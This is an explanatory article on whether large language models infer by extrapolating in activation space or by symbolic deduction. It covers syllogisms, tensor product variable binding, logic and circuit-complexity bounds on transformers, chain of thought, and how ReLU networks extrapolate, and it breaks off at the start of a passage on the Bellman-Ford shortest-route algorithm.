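# Whether large language models reason by extrapolation in activation space or by symbolic deduction

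## The two accounts of how language models infer

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers fit these numbers to a very large body of text until the model predicts well how a text continues. Such models answer questions, write programs and solve problems that seem to require logical reasoning, but researchers disagree about how they produce the answers. Some hold that a model extrapolates from its training text using the geometry of its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every step. Others have found components inside the network that behave like the variables and rules of a symbolic system such as formal logic. Even when the two accounts lead to the same expectations about every familiar problem, they can differ on unfamiliar ones.

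### One argument carried out in two ways

If all labradors are dogs and all dogs are canines, then all labradors are canines. Logicians call an argument of this shape a syllogism, and this particular form is traditionally called Barbara. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) writes it with letters: all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C.

A program that works by rule needs only the form of the premises. It splits each premise into a quantifier ("all"), a subject and a predicate. It checks that the predicate of one premise is the same term as the subject of the other, binds A to "labradors", B to "dogs" and C to "canines", and fills in "all A are C" to get "all labradors are canines". Researchers build test material in much the same way. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024), for example, substitutes triples such as siameses, cats and felines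 into a fixed schema. The program does not use the meaning of "labrador", so it would work equally well with an invented noun.

Such a rule tracks validity. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) defines a syllogism as valid if the truth of the premises implies the truth of the conclusion. This depends only on the syllogism's form, not on what its terms mean. A conclusion is plausible if it fits what is true of the actual world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) gives examples in which validity and plausibility differ. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, but its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid because the premises don't support the conclusion, even though the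 conclusion is true.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, handles the labradors differently. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer adds two updates to the running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

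$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention update, which is the sum of several attention heads' outputs, moves information between positions. Each head weights the current position and every earlier one by learned relevance, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that which positions a head copies from is separable from what it copies. This matters to the dispute because a head could in principle copy whichever word fills a certain role. The feed-forward update works on each position separately and resembles a memory lookup. Its units detect patterns in the residual stream, and each active unit adds its own stored vector.

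After the last layer $L$, a normalising step (LN) and a matrix $W_U$ turn the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

A good model gives "canines" a high probability after "so all labradors are". Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, and a large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

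Nobody wrote the Barbara form into this arithmetic. Gradient descent sets the adjustable numbers, or weights, during training. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token in a text. It then computes the direction in which changing all the weights together would raise that probability most steeply, and shifts them slightly that way. It repeats this over a corpus that, for modern models, routinely contains trillions of tokens.

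Training then stops, and the weights stay fixed when a user asks about labradors. "Gradient-based" therefore describes how the function was learned and leaves open how it computes an answer, which could be by carrying out a rule. Models can also adapt to examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, write such a model as $f_\theta(x, D)$, where the weights $\theta$ stay the same and the examples $D$ are input alongside the question $x$.

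Inputs are out of distribution if they come from a different source or range than the training data. The term is vague unless the writer specifies how the inputs differ. A syllogism about invented animals uses new words in an ordinary form, while a chain of twenty premises about dogs and mammals is new in its length. A model might handle one and fail on the other.

### Who holds which position

*Epistemology of Generative AI* (Levin, 2026), a philosophical preprint, gives the most sweeping statement of the geometric account. It describes inference as navigation of a learned manifold, a smooth, curved region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The vectors of meaningful text lie on or near this manifold. Levin's argument starts from facts about spaces with many dimensions. Two random vectors of length one in a space of $n$ dimensions have an average dot product of zero, with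 variance $1/n$, so they are nearly perpendicular when $n$ is large. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Training therefore has room for an enormous number of distinctions, and related items stand out because their vectors align. On this view, the model produces "canines" because the prompt has led to a region where that continuation fits. Levin calls this a third mode of producing knowledge, beside symbolic reasoning and statistical recombination.

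One objection is that this redescribes interpolation, the filling of gaps between known data points. Levin replies that training has to discover the manifold, whereas interpolation works in a space already given, and that the regions between training examples are vast compared with the examples themselves. Both points count somewhat against the view that a model is a lookup table that blends nearby entries. But they concern only what the space permits, and a space with room for exponentially many directions also has room for directions that encode variables. Levin gives no experiment on what any model does in that space.

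Other researchers who use geometric language give logic a larger role. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, treat reasoning as a smooth flow through representation space in which logical statements control the velocity. They test this by keeping the deductions the same and changing the subject matter. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a geometric code for task context that carries over to new stimuli. Because the code does not depend on the particular stimulus, it is close to what others would call a variable.

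*Exactness at Inference* (2026) flatly denies that language models apply rules. It argues that a model that answers a syllogism correctly is predicting a token sequence whose structure is common in its training data, not executing "human(X) implies mortal(X)". Its example is a network that has fitted vectors for Paris, France and Europe until the distances between them agree. The network can place Paris in Europe because the geometry of the vectors encodes that fact, but it can't infer that Kyoto is in Asia through Japan because it has no vector for Kyoto. This example describes a system with one vector per known entity better than it describes a language model, which can build an unfamiliar word from familiar tokens and so always has some vectors to work with.

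*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) likewise calls model inference purely statistical, and attributes its successes to reasoning patterns in human text. The paper suggests that where a model outperforms people, it may have been trained on many similar examples. That may well be right in a given case, but it is too easy as a general reply, because without access to the training data it can be used to explain any success.

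Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, defend a middle position that they call context-directed extrapolation. They argue that a model answers from priors, meaning regularities absorbed in training, and that the prompt selects which priors apply. In their example, the prompt is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and the model answers 12, having picked up from the first two sums that the task is a + b + 1. They use this against the view that models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that only string together likely words. The most likely token after "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is almost certainly 11, so a stochastic parrot would get the example wrong.

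The same authors deny that such feats amount to advanced reasoning. They argue that the person who writes the examples has already found the generalisation, and the model only has to follow it. They therefore conclude that the abilities of language models are predictable and controllable, and that fears of agency emerging without warning are misplaced. If the prompt lacks the right cues, or the training data lack the right material, the model falls back on whatever is statistically likely and produces fluent falsehoods.

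The account is sensible, but its example refutes only the view that models parrot their training data. A system that applied the rule a + b + 1 would also answer 12, so the example doesn't distinguish extrapolation from rule-following. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues offer better evidence from a copying task. If token A is followed by token B in a random sequence, a model that meets A again will predict B. This looks like a small algorithm, yet the ability weakens when the tokens are rare in the training data. However, the copying mechanism could still be general and perform worse on rare tokens because their vectors are poorer. Predicting a model's behaviour from its priors also requires knowing those priors, and the researchers themselves note that training data are often confidential.

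Other researchers look for symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. These are internal processes that represent a role independently of the item filling it and then operate on the role. Griffiths and colleagues survey several candidates. Induction heads do the copying just described, largely regardless of content. Function vectors are activation patterns that researchers extract from a few worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. When researchers insert one into an unrelated prompt, the model performs the task. Symbol abstraction heads are attention heads that convert items into abstract variables. Griffiths and colleagues add that such circuits are often brittle, and that one well-studied circuit breaks when the syntax changes slightly.

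Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place the two accounts at opposite ends of a spectrum rather than choosing between them. In their analysis, training data in which each next token depends on little preceding text favours reasoning in steps that the model can recombine, while dependence on more text favours pattern recognition. The same model could therefore fall at different points on the spectrum for different tasks.

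### Vectors and symbols at different levels

Part of the disagreement disappears once the levels of description are clear. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how a physical system realises them. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order they present their goods in, and arithmetic captures that expectation without describing gears or chips.

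A language model's vectors and matrix products belong near the bottom of this scheme. Every transformer has them, whether or not it reasons, so their presence cannot settle the dispute. At the top, logic may correctly describe the problem that a model solves when it completes syllogisms. Griffiths and colleagues expect this because the training text comes from people using language, mathematics and program code, which are all symbolic systems. They also warn that behaviour that fits a logic does not show that logical rules operate inside the model, because a different kind of process may approximate the logic extremely well.

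The remaining dispute is about the algorithmic level. In the labrador case, the question is whether some internal state represents the middle term, whichever noun fills it, and whether later layers operate on that state. Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, lists four requirements for deduction at this level without prescribing a format: the system must be able to access "dogs" as a separate part of the premise; "dogs" must keep its meaning from one premise to the next; the chain of inclusion must survive the step to the conclusion; and the system must distinguish "all A are B" from "all B are A". Vectors could meet all four. Wu nevertheless argues that scaling up statistical learning will not be enough unless the representations themselves reorganise, because probabilistic methods cannot approximate a guarantee. That is a strict standard, since people also let their knowledge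 of the world interfere with judgments of validity, and few would conclude that people never deduce.

### Four tests

The accounts lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment, though none of the experiments is decisive alone.

The simplest test is to change an argument's content and keep its form. A model that applies a rule for Barbara (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) should judge the argument valid whether it is about labradors, cats that are canines or invented nouns. A model that extrapolates should do better when the conclusion sounds like something people write. People more readily call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues report that language models show this content effect too. The result is evidence against a process that uses only form, but models could still be applying a rule whose output some other process then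 biases.

A related test is whether a rule works for items that played no part in learning it, as in the Kyoto example. Such items can be new to different degrees, because a rare word, an invented word and a random string differ in how much their tokens share with the training data. A decline in performance from one to the next is more informative than a single pass or fail.

A model may also have to combine known steps in new ways. For example, a model that has learned single links of the form "all A are B" might be given them in an order or a chain length that never occurred in training. Nadgir and colleagues report that small transformers can handle such combinations when each step depends on only a little recent context. Failure on long chains is harder to interpret, since a rule-following system with limited memory would also fail, much as people lose track of a sentence with too many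 nested clauses.

Finally, the pattern of a model's errors can reveal more than its accuracy score. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by Thomas McCoy and others in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so errors of this kind depend on how far a task is from the training data. If errors depended on logical form instead, a model would fail on the same syllogisms whether the nouns were real words, such as "labradors", or nonsense. Later models may well count better, but the same method can be used to test them.

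## What vectors and transformers can express: symbols, variables and logic

The symbolic account could be rejected without any experiment if vectors could not represent variables, or if a transformer's layers could not compute logical functions. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued in the 1980s about whether vectors can represent variables, and computer scientists have since proved theorems about whether transformers can compute logical functions.

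### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought operates on structured symbols. They observed that someone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs, and they called this pattern systematicity. Structured symbols would explain it because the two thoughts would consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do, and a mind that could build one arrangement could build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a system that operates on such symbols classical. The idea derives from the machines of Alan Turing and John von Neumann, which also compute by operating on symbols.

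Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units that sum weighted signals from one another. One pattern of activity in such a network could stand for "dogs chase cats" and an unrelated pattern for "cats chase dogs", so a network might be able to represent the first but not the second. They accept that a network can run a classical system, much as transistors run a spreadsheet, but argue that the network then describes only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, but if connectionists explain it by building structured symbols out of units, they have implemented the classical theory rather than offered an alternative to it.

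The premise that structured symbols explain systematicity is questionable, because a programmer could write a classical system whose grammar permits "dogs chase cats" and forbids "cats chase dogs". Connectionists wanted an alternative to the classical theory, so merely implementing it counted as a defeat. But in the dispute over language models, a network that had learned to implement structured symbols would confirm the symbolic account. The dilemma also leaves little room for the interesting case, a network whose symbolic structure is only approximate.

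### Binding a filler to a role by multiplication

Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), gave a general method for putting structured symbols into vectors. It performs variable binding, the temporary linking of a role (such as "the one who chases") to the item that fills it (such as "dog"). Every role and every filler gets its own vector. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$ and arranges the results in a table, the outer product $f r^\top$. To represent a whole structure, one adds the tables:

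$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the chaser role be $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and the chased role $r_2 = (0, 1)$. Let "dog" be $d = (1, 0)$ and "cat" be $c = (0, 1)$. Fillers and roles can share the same numbers here because fillers determine the rows of the table and roles determine the columns. "Dogs chase cats" is then

$$T = d\,r_1^\top + c\,r_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

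and "cats chase dogs" is

$$c\,r_1^\top + d\,r_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two word vectors would give $(1, 1)$ for both sentences, so the information about who chases whom would be lost.

To find the chaser, one takes the dot product of each row of $T$ with $r_1$. For "dogs chase cats" this gives

$$T r_1 = d\,(r_1 \cdot r_1) + c\,(r_2 \cdot r_1) = 1 \cdot d + 0 \cdot c = (1, 0)$$

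which is "dog". The same operation would return any other vector in that role, including one for an animal that the system had never met. In this sense $r_1$ works as a variable.

The example works so neatly because the two roles are perpendicular and their dot product is zero. Suppose instead that the chased role is $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. It still has length one, but its dot product with $r_1$ is now 0.6. The sentence becomes

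$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T r_1 = d + 0.6\,c = (1, 0.6)$$

The answer is still closer to "dog" than to "cat", but it includes part of the "cat" vector. Adding a third role can change the answer to "cat". Suppose "a dog leads a cat to a cat" has the leader in role $r_1$, the animal led in $r_2$ and the destination in $r_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$, which also overlaps with $r_1$ by 0.6. Asking for the leader now gives $d + 1.2\,c$, and the nearest word is "cat". A classical program with three labelled slots would not make this mistake, because similar labels do not cause the contents of its slots to mix. In the vector system, the size of the error depends on how much the roles overlap and how many other bindings are present.

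Fillers can sometimes be recovered without error even when role vectors overlap. The lecture slides *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Penn) explain that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, is enough if the vectors are perpendicular and of length one. If the vectors are only linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the network needs the Widrow-Hoff rule, which corrects errors. In the two-role case above, reading out with $(1, -0.75)$ instead of $r_1$ cancels the cat exactly. Three role vectors in two dimensions cannot all be linearly independent, so no such correction is available for them. *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) describes the representation as saturating gracefully as structures grow.

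Interference is smaller in high-dimensional spaces because, as Levin notes, random directions there are nearly perpendicular. With random roles of length one in $n$ dimensions and $m$ other bindings to unrelated fillers, the interference is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ times the size of the right answer, which is a tenth for 100 other bindings in 10,000 dimensions. But the outer product of two vectors of 1,000 numbers has a million entries, far more than a residual stream holds, so a language model that used this scheme would need short role vectors or a compressed version.

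Researchers still disagreed about whether such models answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several and says it is generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. One difficulty is that the four numbers in the table for "dogs chase cats" do not determine which roles and fillers it contains. The table is the identity matrix, and binding the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ to itself and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ to itself, then adding the results, produces the same matrix. Which roles and fillers it contains depends on which directions later operations read out, so researchers who look for binding in pretrained models intervene on activations as well as inspecting them.

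### Transformers as formulas of logic

Theorists study a simplified transformer that reads a string of tokens and either accepts or rejects it. They fix the number of layers and ask for which sets of strings some choice of weights would make it accept every string in the set and reject all others, whatever their length. The answer depends on how they idealise attention. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every available position some weight. In unique hard attention, a head puts all its weight on the single position with the highest score. In average hard attention, it divides the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score.

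The cleanest result concerns unique hard attention. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, recount a proof that such transformers, when each position can attend only to earlier ones and has no other information about its place, accept exactly the sets of strings that first-order logic can define. In this logic, variables range over positions in the string. Formulas combine basic statements such as "position $i$ holds the letter a" or "$i$ comes before $j$" with "and", "or", "not", "for some position" ($\exists$) and "for every position" ($\forall$). For example, the formula

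$$\exists i\,[\,a(i) \wedge b(i+1)\,]$$

is true of every string in which an a stands directly before a b.

One can build a transformer that evaluates a given logical formula exactly, with every step done in ordinary vector arithmetic. It computes the truth values of the formula's smallest parts first, then those of the larger parts built from them. For each part, one number in the vector at every position is 1 if that part is true there and 0 if it is false. A feed-forward layer computes "not $\varphi$" as $1 - x$, and "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" as $x + \max(0, y - x)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the truth values of $\varphi$ and $\psi$. Attention handles statements about other positions. If heads can also attend to later positions, a head evaluates "$\varphi$ is true here or later" by putting all its weight on the nearest such position where $\varphi$ is true.

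Transformers with hard attention can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, even when they have full information about positions. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, where each gate can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Such circuits cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of a's (parity) or more a's than b's, so these transformers cannot either.

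Softmax attention can compare quantities, because a head that spreads its weight evenly computes an average, such as the fraction of a's. As *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes, plain first-order logic is too weak to describe such models. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use an extension with a majority quantifier: $\mathsf{M}i.\,\varphi(i)$ is true if $\varphi$ holds at half of the positions or more. One of their examples describes strings in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's:

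$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists k, \ell\,[\,a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\,]$$

At least half of the letters are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that this logic can express any log-precision transformer that accepts or rejects strings. In a log-precision transformer, the number of bits for each computed value grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Without some growth, a head could not spread its weight evenly over very long inputs, because each share would round to zero. They estimate that this happens at about 100 million tokens for a common 16-bit number format and about 2,000 tokens for an 8-bit one. The proof replaces each component of the transformer with a small circuit. These circuits belong to TC⁰, the class that results from adding majority gates to AC⁰, and the logic with majority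 quantifiers describes the same class when a simple procedure generates the circuits. The theorem does not establish the converse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many formulas have no equivalent transformer.

The matching logic also changes with details of the arithmetic. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies an older design in which one part of the network processes the input and a second part generates the output. It assumes softmax attention, ordinary floating-point numbers and no position information. When such a network adds up many rounded numbers, the sum eventually stops changing, so the network can distinguish counts only up to some limit. It can recognise strings with exactly five a's, but it cannot tell whether a string has more a's than b's for strings of every length. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, a transformer can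 easily make that comparison. These theorems hold exactly for their idealised models, but applying any of them to a commercial model requires a further argument.

### A task believed to need more depth

Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Deciding whether the whole list returns every cup to its original place is called the word problem for S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five items. A person can solve it by keeping track of the cups. A circuit can be faster by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one remains. This takes six rounds for 64 instructions, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a number of layers that grows logarithmically with input length form the class NC¹, and David Barrington proved in 1986 that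 the cup problem is among the hardest in it.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if they are right, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem at every length when it has to answer immediately. A deep model can still succeed on short lists, since it may well have enough layers for six rounds of merging. It has difficulty only as the lists keep growing.

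Long chains of syllogisms raise a similar problem. Suppose a prompt contains premises of the form "all A are B" in jumbled order and asks whether all labradors are vertebrates. If each premise is an arrow from one term to another, the question is whether a path of arrows leads from "labradors" to "vertebrates". *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists this path-finding problem among those that a transformer cannot solve at every length in a single pass, assuming that TC⁰ differs from NL, a class that contains NC¹. This assumption is also unproved. If it holds, a model could represent the rule for Barbara perfectly and still fail on long chains because it lacks the depth to apply the rule enough times.

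### Written steps as extra depth

A model can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order of the cups after every instruction. Each pass then needs only the last recorded order and the next instruction, however long the list of instructions is.

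Li and colleagues prove a general version of this idea. A Boolean circuit is a list of gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier gates. Their transformer computes one gate per written token. Attention retrieves the values of the gate's inputs, the feed-forward layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. With $T$ written steps, the transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates, up to a constant factor. The gain depends on later passes being able to read the written results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once.

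Very short chains add little. If the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length, a circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel, and log-precision models remain within TC⁰, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Merrill and Sabharwal show what longer chains make possible, assuming average hard attention and slightly modified normalisation. With a number of steps proportional to the input's length, a model can simulate any finite-state machine, which covers the cup problem. With a number proportional to the square of the length, it can solve path-finding. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These include the satisfiability of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". Merrill and Sabharwal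 add that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

Their proof also includes an exact memory lookup with vectors. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. To read the tape at position $q$, the transformer has to retrieve the last symbol it wrote there. It represents $q$ by the vector $(q, 1, -q, -1)$, scaled to length one. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if their positions are equal, so a hard-attention head can select the right entry. However, the vectors for positions 10 and 11 have a dot product of about 0.99996. Unless it magnified that difference, softmax attention would blend the two entries, which is the same kind of interference as in Smolensky's tables.

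Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, the models were in most cases right about 20% of the time, no better than choosing one of five numbers at random. They did no better when training supplied the correct intermediate results as targets but did not let the model read them back. Models that wrote out the intermediate results solved the task well. This suggests that the extra serial steps matter, not just the extra information in training. But they trained a separate model for each list length, so the experiment does not test whether a model can extend the method to longer lists.

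Some designs, called looped transformers, add extra steps without writing words by feeding the activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work has shown that looped transformers can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought allows, with the same number of iterations. How trained models use their written steps is a separate, empirical question.

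### What the theorems leave open

Even if some set of weights computes a function, gradient descent may not find those weights. The standard example is parity, which a softmax transformer with position information can express. Lin and Barcelo report that training one to do so with high accuracy seems extremely difficult. This is probably because changing any single letter from a to b changes the parity of the whole string. The same change affects which letter is in the majority only when the counts are close, and transformers learn the majority task efficiently. Lin and Barcelo also describe work by Huang and others, who studied a restricted logic that can only count how often something was true at earlier positions. Huang and others proved a theorem, and confirmed it in experiments, linking this logic to tasks that transformers trained on short strings can also do on longer ones. The logic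 can express majority but not parity. Such a result is more useful for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs than a bound on what transformers can express.

Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that their 2022 theorem challenges a rigid distinction between symbolic and neural models. It does in one respect, since a formula in a fairly simple logic can describe which inputs a log-precision transformer accepts. But the variables in that formula range over token positions, not over dogs and canines, and evaluating it is not the same as deriving a conclusion from premises. The same paper proves that the output of any log-precision transformer equals one binary digit of the quotient of two whole numbers that logical formulas can define from the input. Describing the output as division or as a logical formula does not show that the model reasons by either method.

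First-order logic can define any finite list of strings by spelling out each one, so a formula can describe even a model that has memorised a thousand valid syllogisms and can do nothing else. A formula can also describe a log-precision transformer that accepts an argument whenever its conclusion sounds true, or one with random weights.

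## How networks trained by gradient descent extrapolate

Many functions fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs, so a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends on which of these functions training produces. Researchers have studied this mainly in networks far smaller and simpler than language models.

### Three meanings of extrapolation

In a geometric sense, a network extrapolates when an input lies outside the convex hull of its training points. The hull contains every weighted average of the points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In a statistical sense, a network extrapolates when the input is out of distribution. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use the word for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, meaning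 inputs that training could not have supplied. In the loosest sense, a model extrapolates whenever it answers by continuing regularities in its training data. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use the word this way in the account they defend, context-directed extrapolation.

An input can be inside the convex hull of the training inputs but outside the training distribution, or the reverse, even when inputs are single numbers. If training inputs are drawn only from the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, then 1.5 can never be drawn, but it is inside the hull if the training set includes 0.5 and 2.5, because it is their average. If the largest training input is 2.98, a new draw of 2.99 is outside the hull but comes from the same distribution. This second case is rare with single numbers but common with long vectors.

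### Why almost every new point is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that practically every new input lies outside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn at random from the inside of a ball in $d$ dimensions. If

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

then the probability that a new point lies in the hull of the others tends to zero as $d$ grows. At $d = 100$ the bound is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion points. The theorem concerns the limit of large $d$, so this figure is only a guide, but a collection of a million images falls short of it by a factor of about ten million. At $d = 1{,}000$ the bound has 148 digits.

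Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius, so a new point is nearly always further out in some direction than any average of the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this fact to argue that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same source.

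Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which are not distributed uniformly in a ball. In one test, they took the activations of an image-recognition network, chose some of the 512 dimensions at random, and counted how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped from 90% with 10 dimensions to 1% with 30. Since networks correctly classify many images outside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside it is a poor indicator of whether a network will generalise well.

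Whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a new point on a circle lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points, but its angle lies between those of two neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, applied this idea to small image classifiers. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the 128 activations in each classifier's last hidden layer. Compressing the activations to eight numbers, or even four, preserved the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates most test images were inside the hull. He also found that a test image's distance from the training examples predicted accuracy better than whether the image was inside the hull.

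The geometric sense of extrapolation is therefore almost useless for deciding how language models reason. Even a program that applied the rule for Barbara perfectly would extrapolate in this sense if someone encoded its premises as vectors of a thousand numbers. The relevant question is how a network's answers change as inputs move away from the training data, and this depends on the kind of network.

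### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Such a unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so its graph is flat on one side of a kink and a straight slope on the other. Adding a few of these bent lines can approximate a curve. Four units are enough for a rough copy of $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-\tfrac12) + \tfrac12\max(0,-x) + \max(0,-x-\tfrac12)$$

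This function equals $x^2$ at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 and is never off by more than 1/16 in between. Past $x = 1$ it has no more kinks, so it continues with slope 1.5 and gives 4 at $x = 3$. With more units the copy would follow the curve more closely, and its slope at the edge would approach 2, the slope of $x^2$ at $x = 1$. Continuing from there gives

$$1 + 2\,(3 - 1) = 5$$

at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. At $x = 10$ it gives 19 instead of 100. More training examples between −1 and 1 would hardly help, because the fit there is already almost perfect.

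Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a trained network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, even though a network could in principle have kinks well beyond its data. The error in the slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes a two-layer network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, they fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond that range.

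Networks trained by gradient descent can extrapolate linear functions if the training data cover every direction. If one input variable was always positive in training, or never changed, the network can fit the data perfectly and still extrapolate incorrectly. Xu and colleagues compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The collection leaves out some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass, so it doesn't determine how the network should treat them.

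### When the architecture matches the task

Xu and colleagues improved extrapolation by choosing an activation function that matched the target function. A two-layer network whose units squared their input, instead of applying a ReLU, extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network with the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of $x$.

Their more interesting case is a task with a known algorithm, finding the length of the shortest route through a network of roads. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly applies

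$$d_k(u) = \min_v\,[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,]$$

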